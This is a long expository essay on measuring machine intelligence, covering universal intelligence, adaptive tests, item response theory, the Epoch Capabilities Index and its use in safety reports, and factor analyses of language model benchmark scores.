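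In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Chess, a maze or a written exam can all be put in the same form.

Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as a weighted sum of an agent's success in every such environment:

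Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in M

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each action after any given history.
- μ is one environment.
- M is the set of all environments whose behaviour a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in other words the length in bits of its shortest description on the reference machine.
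- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment.

This is the general formula for a benchmark average, with all computable environments as the items and 2^(−K) as the weights. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter's weights halve with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment of complexity 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one of complexity 20. The justification is again Occam's razor, since an agent that expects simple explanations to be right should do well on average.

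Legg and Hutter checked that the ranking made sense by considering several example agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude learner that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

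A learner that looks two steps ahead generally does even better. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will normally rest. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

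This definition doesn't use people as the model, the judge, the source of tasks or the unit. It meets the requirement of a graded result, but it isn't factorial because it gives a single total. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest restricting the environments to measure something more specific. For example, if actions affect the rewards but not what the agent sees next, the test measures prediction but not planning.

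### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ, since K is not computable and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, but in practice they check for a large number of particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't provide a practical test.

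Legg and Hutter suggested generating programs at random and using them as environments. In 2011, Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a prototype that did this with a very small programming language. Random sampling produces short programs more often than long ones, so an average over the sample favours simple environments without anyone having to calculate K.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had found that sampling alone would not be enough. In many simple environments the reward is the same whatever the agent does, so those environments can't distinguish one agent from another. Their anytime test, which a tester can stop at any moment and still get an estimate, made several changes:

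| Problem with the definition | Change in the anytime test |
|---|---|
| There are infinitely many environments | A finite sample, with no repeats |
| Each interaction lasts for ever | A time limit for each environment |
| K is not computable | A variant of Kt: the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time |
| In some environments actions make no difference | Only environments where actions can always still affect the reward |
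| Random behaviour can earn a good score | Rewards from −1 to +1, balanced so that random behaviour averages 0 |
| Agents differ enormously in speed and ability | Complexity and time limits that change during the test |

In one example of a balanced environment, a robot faces three buttons, each with a cell above it. A white ball appears in one cell and a black ball in another, in one of four equally likely arrangements. Pressing the button under the white ball gives a reward of +1, pressing the one under the black ball gives −1, and pressing the third gives 0. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, while one that always presses the second or always presses the third averages −0.25. The environment is balanced because random pressing averages exactly 0. A robot that has learned to press the button under the white ball averages 1.

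The test begins with the simplest environments and perhaps a microsecond in each. Every new environment lasts half as long again as the previous one, so the limit passes one second after about 35 environments. Complexity follows the agent's results:

new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward ÷ 2)

If an agent is at complexity 8, an average reward of 0.5 raises the complexity to 10, and an average reward of −0.5 lowers it to 6. Because the drop is proportional to the loss, an agent can only get back to the easy environments by failing on purpose if it loses a proportionate amount of reward.

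The final score is the average reward over all the environments. An agent that succeeds moves up a level until it stops succeeding, which would push everyone's average towards zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect agents that learn to keep an average above zero, because complex environments contain simple patterns that an agent can still exploit, but they leave open whether this holds for their version of complexity. The level an agent reaches seems to me at least as informative as its average, though they treat it only as extra information.

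### Twenty people against Q-learning

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gave a simplified version of the test to a program and to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The program used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every reward.

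Each of the seven exercises used a small network of 3 to 9 cells and ran for 20 to 80 steps. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around the network in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The test-taker saw the whole network but did not know which character was which. The researchers designed the test to take a person about 20 minutes. The program also took each person's set of exercises.

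| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (random behaviour: 0) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. Both groups did worse as complexity increased, as the theory predicts. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the movement pattern of Good and Evil and measuring the length of the result. Based on the squared correlations, this estimate accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in people's rewards and 20 per cent in the program's. The number of cells had no significant effect.

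The comparison favoured the program in one respect, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and chosen the best. People had no such preparation, although they could carry over what they learned from one exercise to the next. Even a well-prepared Q-learning program can do very little outside tasks of this kind. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider it very intelligent, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

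Four years earlier, Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. On that view, the result is a real finding about people. I find Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' view more convincing, because seven small networks with repeating patterns are a very poor sample of all computable environments. But their argument relies on a judgement about people and Q-learning that they made before the test, so they are using a comparison with humans to validate a test that was supposed to do without one. Checking a test against an obvious ranking is reasonable, just as we would reject a thermometer that showed ice to be hotter than steam. But such a test is hardest to check on systems whose ranking isn't already obvious, which are the ones we would most like to use it on.

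Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, note that the prototype did not adapt to the test-taker, used simple patterns, included no noise and did not measure social behaviour. They also distinguish being universal from being valid. A test is universal if every kind of subject can take it, and the prototype may have been universal while failing to measure intelligence.

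They also show that giving everyone the same task still leaves a choice of interface. The prototype's exercises can appear as a string of characters or as coloured squares with arrows for the rewards. Both contain the same information, but people would typically score much higher with the squares. On their account, a fair interface neither adds nor hides information about the task. Many interfaces meet this rule, so a low score may reflect the interface instead of the test-taker's ability.

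### The choice of reference machine

The weights in universal intelligence depend on the reference machine, and changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose environment A takes 3 bits to describe on machine U and 8 on machine V, while environment B takes 8 bits on U and 3 on V. One agent earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, and a second agent does the opposite. If only these two environments are counted, the first agent scores 1/8 on machine U and the second scores 1/256. On machine V, the scores are reversed.

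The guarantee that K changes only by a fixed amount doesn't prevent this. The amount here is 5 bits, but the weights are powers of 2, so a 5-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 32. A 100-bit difference would change it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine. They proposed allowing only very simple machines, and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any computable agent, however unintelligent, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also showed that a poor choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly.

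Testers can make results depend less on the choice of reference machine. The C-test accepts only series in which one pattern is much simpler than the alternatives, so a moderate change of reference machine doesn't alter the answer. Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out environments below some level of complexity, since the simplest ones are the most sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it isn't clear where to set the level, and that the simple environments are needed for testing weak agents.

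The measure still depends on the choice of reference machine, so I think calling it "universal" overstates its generality. But a published reference machine stays fixed when new systems arrive, whereas an IQ scale shifts with the population. A tester could also recalculate a ranking using several reasonable reference machines and report whether it changes.

### Weights, worlds and resources

Even with an agreed reference machine, the weights may emphasise the wrong environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95 per cent of the total weight, though the exact share depends on the machine. An agent could therefore handle many complex environments well and still score badly because of a few trivial ones.

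Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics is impossible to compute, so a world like ours should be in their set, but its weight would be tiny. If the shortest description of a world with solid objects and other people takes 1,000 bits, which is surely too few, the weight of that world is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues consider this problem the main lesson of their trial. They argue that favouring simple descriptions leaves no room for rich interaction, and that a better test would give more weight to social abilities and to knowledge that builds up over time.

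The usual reply is that complex worlds contain many simple patterns, so an agent that is good at finding simple patterns will also find them there. This is plausible for physical regularities such as day and night, but less convincing for other people, whose behaviour changes in response to the agent's own. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) therefore placed learning algorithms together in cooperative and competitive settings and varied the intelligence of the other agents. This adds social interaction to the test, but makes the result depend on which other agents the tester includes.

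Another problem is that a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one that behaves elaborately but always gives the maximum reward. They still weight environments by complexity because they want to reward the use of Occam's razor. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) instead weights tasks by the complexity of an acceptable solution, so an elaborate environment in which doing nothing succeeds would count as easy.

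The two camps also disagree about whether resources should count. Legg and Hutter would call an agent intelligent even if it succeeded everywhere by looking up answers in an impossibly large table, since only its performance matters. Nor would they consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring time makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because slow and exhaustive search would do. An exhaustive searcher can therefore do well on Legg and Hutter's definition and badly on a version of the anytime test with a short time limit, without either calculation being wrong. Chollet's definition instead penalises a system for the knowledge and experience it needs to reach its level of skill.

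### Compression and language models

The compression test is the idea most closely connected to today's language models. A program that predicts the next character of a text well can also store the text in less space, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. Matthew Mahoney proposed using text compression in place of the Turing test, and the Hutter Prize originally rewarded programs that compressed a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. In 2007, well before large language models, Legg and Hutter put the best programs at about 1.5 bits per character of English and people at about 1.

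A compression score is graded, and a computer can calculate it without a human judge. But people wrote the text being compressed, so the tasks still come from humans. Legg and Hutter add that a young child knows a lot about acting in the world that would help little in compressing an encyclopedia.

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) returned to items with a mathematical basis and applied them to leading AI models. The test combines compression with prediction, has no fixed upper limit and becomes more complex as it goes on. The paper calls it "human-agnostic" because it does not rely on human-written questions and expected answers. Like the C-test, it therefore avoids the human ceiling that comes with an answer key. The Perl program's success is still a reason for caution, because a system built for this kind of pattern could do well on such items and be useless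 at everything else. Ruling that out would require results on quite different tasks.

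## Graded measures: difficulty and ability on one scale

After ranking tasks by complexity, a tester still has to turn a system's successes and failures on them into a measure of the system. Testers usually report the percentage of correct answers, but that percentage depends on the mix of easy and hard items in the test.

### Performance and ability

Suppose that a system's chance of solving an item depends on only two numbers, the difficulty of the item and the ability of the system:

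chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If difficulty and ability are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is one half. A system with an ability of 3 has these chances:

| Difficulty of the item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

This system will score about 70 per cent on a test with items spread evenly over levels 1, 2 and 3, and about 30 per cent on a test with items spread evenly over levels 3, 4 and 5. Its performance, meaning its average score on a given set of items, differs between the tests, but its ability is 3 in both cases.

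Comparing scores from different tests can therefore put systems in the wrong order. A second system with an ability of 4 would score 50 per cent on the harder test. Anyone who saw only the scores of 70 and 50 per cent would choose the first system, even though it is weaker.

*Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) calls the two approaches task-oriented and ability-oriented measurement. Performance is the right thing to measure when the test resembles the job. A firm that wants software to translate its own manuals should test it on a sample of those manuals and average the scores. The ADeLe Team, a research group that includes Hernández-Orallo, objects that measuring performance no longer works for general-purpose systems, because people use them for far more kinds of task than any test contains. In his 2014 lecture, Hernández-Orallo used the example of aeronautics,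 where engineers describe aircraft by properties such as speed, altitude and load. A cargo plane and a supersonic jet meet different requirements on the same properties.

A disadvantage of ability is that nobody observes it directly. The equation above is a hypothesis about how the system behaves, and it would be false for a machine that failed easy items and passed hard ones.

### Characteristic curves

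A characteristic curve plots a system's chance of success against difficulty. For the system above, the curve passes through the five values in the table and falls in an S shape from near 100 per cent for very easy items to near 0 for very hard ones. By convention, the system's ability is the difficulty at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is steepest at that point, so items near it are the most informative about the system. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a system whose results are predictable below level 5 and above level 15, so a tester can use only items from the levels in between.

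The 50 per cent convention can affect which system ranks higher. Suppose that system A's chance of success falls slowly, from 80 per cent at difficulty level 0.2 to 50 per cent at level 3, while system B's falls steeply, from 80 per cent at level 1.8 to 50 per cent at level 2.5. A has the higher ability by the usual convention, but someone who needs a success rate of 80 per cent would do better with B, which achieves it on much harder items.

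The curve is also a check on the difficulty scale. If a system succeeds as often on items rated hard as on items rated easy, the scale does not measure what is hard for that system. The ADeLe Team drew such curves for 15 language models, using levels from written rubrics, and success generally fell as the level rose. However, the number of items behind each point ranges from one to more than 4,000.

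### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

What an ability score allows one to say depends on the type of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race show who was faster, but not by how much.
- On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.
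- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length is an example, and so is the number of actions a player takes in a game.

The percentage of correct answers is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but a much weaker scale for ability. On the easier of the two tests above, raising a system's ability from 3 to 4 adds about 15 percentage points to its score, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about 8. Someone looking only at the percentages would conclude that progress had almost halved, even though ability rose by one unit each time.

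Ability scores on the equation's scale have no true zero because only differences affect the predictions, so calling one system twice as able as another is meaningless. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any item by about 2.7. The Elo system for chess uses the same equation with an opponent in place of the item, and one unit of ability corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

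Whether equal steps on this scale are equal steps in ability is a harder question. Let A stand for exp(ability) and D for exp(difficulty). The equation then becomes:

chance of success = A / (A + D)

The rescaled model makes the same predictions, but abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. A series of systems that improved steadily on the first scale improves faster and faster on the second, and no test result could be evidence for one scale over the other. The data support a ranking and a statement about odds, but whether progress is steady depends on which scale the tester chooses.

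### Where difficulty comes from

All of this assumes that each item already has a difficulty. Testers can get one from three sources, each with its own costs:

| Source | Example | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of a population of test-takers | The share of systems that fail the item | Many systems' results on every item | New items, and items that everyone passes or everyone fails |
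| Properties of the item | Program length, number of steps, added noise | A theory of what makes this kind of task hard | Properties that don't matter to the system under test |
| Human effort or success | The time an expert needs, or the share of people who succeed | Recruiting and paying suitable people | Tasks no person can do, and tasks whose difficulty differs between people and machines |

The first source requires no understanding of the task. In his lecture, Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty as anything that goes up as the average expected result of a set of systems goes down, which applies equally to a chess problem and a translation. The weakness is that difficulty then depends on which systems are in the set. If the set contains only programs that cannot process images, recognizing a cat in a photograph becomes an extremely hard item.

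Measuring difficulty from properties of the item avoids this dependence and can be done before anyone takes the test. It also lets a tester produce items harder than any existing system can solve. Levin complexity is the most general property of this kind, but simpler ones are common. To make an item harder, a tester can blur a photograph, add digits to the numbers in a sum or, in a game, give the opponents more information and resources.

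A property can make a task harder for one system and not for another. Extra digits make mental arithmetic much harder for a person but hardly affect a pocket calculator. Even a well-motivated measure may explain little of the results, as complexity explained little of the people's results in the Q-learning trial. Such properties also have no common unit, since nothing determines how much blur equals one more digit.

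Human effort provides a common unit that readers understand immediately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to measure a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. But the order of difficulty can be quite different for machines. The ARC-AGI-3 games were at first far easier for people than for AI models, while long sums are far easier for a calculator than for people. If a test mixes items of both kinds, a machine may fail many that people find easy and pass many that people find hard, so its characteristic curve hardly falls.

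A tester can check one source against another. If program length predicts which items a varied group of systems will fail, both measures become more credible. If it doesn't, at least one of them is wrong for those systems.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to make better use of the first source. Simply counting failures confuses hard items with weak test-takers, because an item that only beginners have tried will look harder than it is. The theory instead estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test-taker together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its original purpose as comparing students who had sat different exams. A common version of the equation is:

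chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the test-taker's ability and D is the item's difficulty. The new quantity, α, is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success changes as ability passes difficulty. When α = 1, this is the equation from the start of the section. Another version adds a number for guessing, since a test-taker who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right.

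The estimation works backwards from a table of results, looking for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce it. A small example shows how this connects different tests. To keep it simple, every slope is 1, and each test counts as a single item with a percentage score:

1. System A scores 73 per cent on test 1 and 50 per cent on test 2. A score of 73 per cent means that A is one unit above the test's difficulty, and 50 per cent means that it is level with it. Test 2 is therefore one unit harder than test 1.
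2. System B has taken only test 2, where it scored 73 per cent. It is one unit above test 2 and so two units above test 1.
3. The equation predicts that B would score 88 per cent on test 1, which it has never taken.

The link depends on A having taken both tests and on the tests requiring the same ability. If test 1 is algebra and test 2 is poetry, the calculation will still produce 88 per cent, but there is little reason to believe it.

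### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, applies this method to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach. Some of its co-authors are from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built on this approach, as Epoch's independent product.

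Ho and colleagues wanted to compare old models with new ones, which is difficult because researchers keep replacing benchmarks and older models have often never been tested on the new ones. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted the equation above, with C as a model's capability, D as a benchmark's difficulty and α as its slope.

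The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so both had to be fixed. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, was given a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The fit used no release dates, but the estimates rose over time in a fairly straight line. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random, the median gain was 0.54 units a year, and 95 per cent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks, although all 100 fits drew on the same collection.

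They also compared capability with METR's time horizon. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62 per cent. The combined measure thus seems to predict the time horizon, which is not part of the collection, better than most of the individual benchmarks do. Because the relation is logarithmic, steady growth in capability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The two versions of the equation in the section on scales differ in the same way.

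Ho and colleagues have weaker evidence for an acceleration. The best fit with one change of pace put the change in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. When they ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend the procedure as a way to flag possible accelerations for further study.

They identify several other limits:

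- Capability is a single number, although some models are better at code and others at images.
- The input is a benchmark's average, so the fit can't use information about which questions a model got wrong.
- Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, though no question had changed.
- The difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have yet done well on them.

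The public index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI now reports each model's value with a 90 per cent interval, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. An index value means little alone, but it corresponds to expected scores on actual benchmarks. These results, which Epoch AI published with an early version of the index, cover school-level word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (OTIS Mock AIME) and very advanced mathematics (FrontierMath):

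| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139 | – | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

The overlaps between columns make it possible to compare Llama 2-7B with GPT-5, which no single column allows. The fit is far from perfect for individual models. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny model for writing code, had an index of only 85 but scored 35 per cent on GSM8K, twice Llama 2-7B's score.

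Because slopes differ, one benchmark can be harder than another for weaker models but easier for stronger ones. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

In 2026, the index became part of safety decisions. Anthropic's policy requires it to judge whether AI is dramatically accelerating AI research, so the company checks its own version of the index for a change in pace. In September, Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, roughly on the trend that had held since Claude Mythos Preview in April, and saw no sign of further acceleration. It considered this result together with internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Epoch AI has also built separate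 indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, the last from about fifteen benchmarks.

### When the scale moves

The ADeLe Team objects that the index is "populational". They argue that its scale is unstable because it depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, and these change every few months. They add that Anthropic's Mythos system card, the report on testing and risks that accompanied the model, discusses the same limitation.

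The earlier example with two tests shows how this can happen. Suppose a third system, C, takes both tests and scores 73 per cent on each. C's results imply that the tests are equally hard, while A's imply that they are one unit apart. The best compromise is a gap of half a unit. If test 1 stays at zero, B's estimated ability falls from 2 to 1.5, and its predicted score on test 1 falls from 88 to 82 per cent, even though B has not been retested.

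But if C had also found test 2 one unit harder, nothing on the scale would have moved, however strong C was. An IQ scale would have shifted, but an item response scale moves only when new results differ from the old ones on the tests' relative difficulty. The larger that difference, the more serious the objection. Language models certainly show some difference of this kind. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general index predicts.

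In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes fitting about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so few could help locate it precisely on the scale. Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with the public ones because only a few results link its internal data to Epoch's. These concerns are mostly about benchmarks, whereas the ADeLe Team's objection also covers the arrival of new models.

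Epoch AI says a model's value may shift slightly even when that model's own data have not changed. It tries to keep its two reference models at 130 and 150, which fixes the zero and the unit of the scale but not the position of any other model. Anthropic says in the Claude Opus 5 card of July 2026 that it repeats the whole fit for every report, so new values don't exactly match old ones, but that the shifts are well within the error bars.

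This is a good answer for comparing models that are far apart, but it is less reassuring for close ones because the error bars are wide. Anthropic put Opus 5 at 162.1, with a 95 per cent interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 at 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. It rightly calls the two indistinguishable. The intervals also come from refits on random selections of 80 per cent of the same benchmarks, so they measure the effect of removing some of today's benchmarks but not of adding next year's, which may test quite different things.

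Using the index to detect acceleration also requires equal steps to mean the same thing all along the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The equation guarantees only that equal rises multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. The S-shaped curve is also an assumption, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fitted about equally well.

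Such choices can greatly affect the result. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its models' progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where it placed the change of pace. It relied mainly on other evidence, including interviews with the researchers responsible for the advances, to conclude that AI assistance had not caused the speed-up.

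## Factorial measures: finding abilities by statistics

A factorial measure can show that a model is good at software and poor at reading charts, which a single index can't. But researchers first have to identify the distinct abilities. Psychologists mainly do this with factor analysis, a statistical method that infers abilities from how test scores vary together.

### From a table of scores to a factor

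Factor analysis starts from a table of scores, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. It is 1 if the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. These correlations form the correlation matrix.

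The analyst then tries to explain the matrix with a few unobserved variables, the factors. The model treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error:

score of system i on test j = λⱼ₁ · fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂ · fᵢ₂ + … + eᵢⱼ

- fᵢ₁ is system i's value on factor 1.
- λⱼ₁ is the loading of test j on factor 1, in other words how strongly the factor affects that test.
- eᵢⱼ is everything else, including luck and whatever is peculiar to the test.

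Analysts usually rescale the scores so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1.

Suppose three tests all correlate at 0.8. A single factor with a loading of about 0.89 on each test reproduces these correlations exactly, because the model's correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The factor accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in each test, and error accounts for the other 20 per cent.

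Principal component analysis is similar to factor analysis but doesn't separate the error. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the total variance as possible, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The three tests have a total variance of 3. The first component has a variance of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, which is 87 per cent of the total, and the other two have 0.2 each.

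The same data therefore give 87 per cent by one method and 80 by the other. An analyst could also report 100 per cent, because the single factor explains all of the variance that the tests share. Even with three unrelated tests, the first component would explain 33 per cent of the total variance. Readers can compare percentages from different studies only if they know the method, the number of tests and which variance each percentage refers to.

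With more than one factor, the analyst also has to choose how to describe them. Suppose two mathematics tests and two reading tests have correlations of 0.8 within each subject and 0.2 between subjects. The first component accounts for 55 per cent of the variance and has positive weights on all four tests. The second accounts for 35 per cent, and its weights for mathematics and reading have opposite signs. A mathematics factor and a reading factor that correlate at 0.25 would explain the matrix just as well as a general factor and a contrast between the subjects. Analysts call the change from one description to another a rotation. All rotations fit the data equally well, so the choice depends on which description people find easier to interpret.

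The data give some evidence about the number of factors. One rule keeps every component that has more variance than a single test. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, shuffles each column of the table to destroy the correlations, then keeps only the components larger than those in the shuffled data.

### The pattern in human results

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He explained this by a general factor, which he called g. Later researchers found positive correlations in almost every set of mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. The g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so in people g hardly depends on which broad set of tests one uses. The general factor also predicts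 success at school and work fairly well.

Most psychologists now place g at the top of a hierarchy of abilities. In the version named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, broad abilities come directly below g. They include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). Narrow abilities make up the lowest level.

A general factor summarises the correlations well whether or not they have a single cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed processing speed, but Godfrey Thomson showed that no such single cause is necessary. If there are 100 small, independent skills of equal importance, and each test uses 80 of them picked at random, any two tests will share about 64 skills and their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. Three such tests would produce the first component of 87 per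 cent in the example above, although nobody has a general ability beyond having many of the small skills.

### One factor, three or eight

Once there were enough language models, researchers began to put models instead of people in the rows of the table. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

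The three factors related differently to how developers had built the models. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). A total score would have hidden this difference, which is a good argument for factorial measures. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

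In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor explained 85 per cent of the variance. However, 19 of the 22 tests were subjects from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, so they shared a format and question style. In a later version of the work, Ilić and Gilles Gignac removed near-duplicates, which cut 3,862 models to 591, and chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from the hierarchy of human abilities. The four-ability model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor that explained 66 per cent of the variance and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They declined to call the general factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because none of the tests covered spatial ability.

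Two studies that used principal component analysis also found a dominant first component. In Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), it explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three components together explained about 97 per cent. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which used newer and more varied benchmarks, including tests of vision and computer use, the first component explained only about half.

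Epoch's next component was borderline significant under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tasks where a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI had filled gaps in the table by estimating missing scores from similar models, which could strengthen or blur a weak pattern like this. But Claude's later results fit the pattern, since they were strong in software and weak in mathematics relative to the general index.

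If mathematics tests correlate no better with one another than with history tests, there is no statistical reason to treat mathematics as a separate ability with its own score. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that benchmarks in the same category correlated only slightly more strongly (median rank correlation 0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless extracted eight factors from 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Much of the apparent conflict with the single-factor studies comes from rotation. Maimon and colleagues required the eight factors to be uncorrelated, and Ilić points out that such rotations make it mathematically impossible for a general factor to appear. Whatever the tasks have in common is divided among the eight factors.

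Some of the eight factors are much better supported than others. The factor for long documents has loadings of about 0.8 or more on eight tasks. For "social and ethical judgment", the highest loading is 0.38, on a test about toxic comments, so the factor explains only about 14 per cent of the variance (0.38 squared) even on that test. Language models proposed the names from summaries of each factor's main tasks, and a definite-sounding name can make a weak factor seem better supported than it is.

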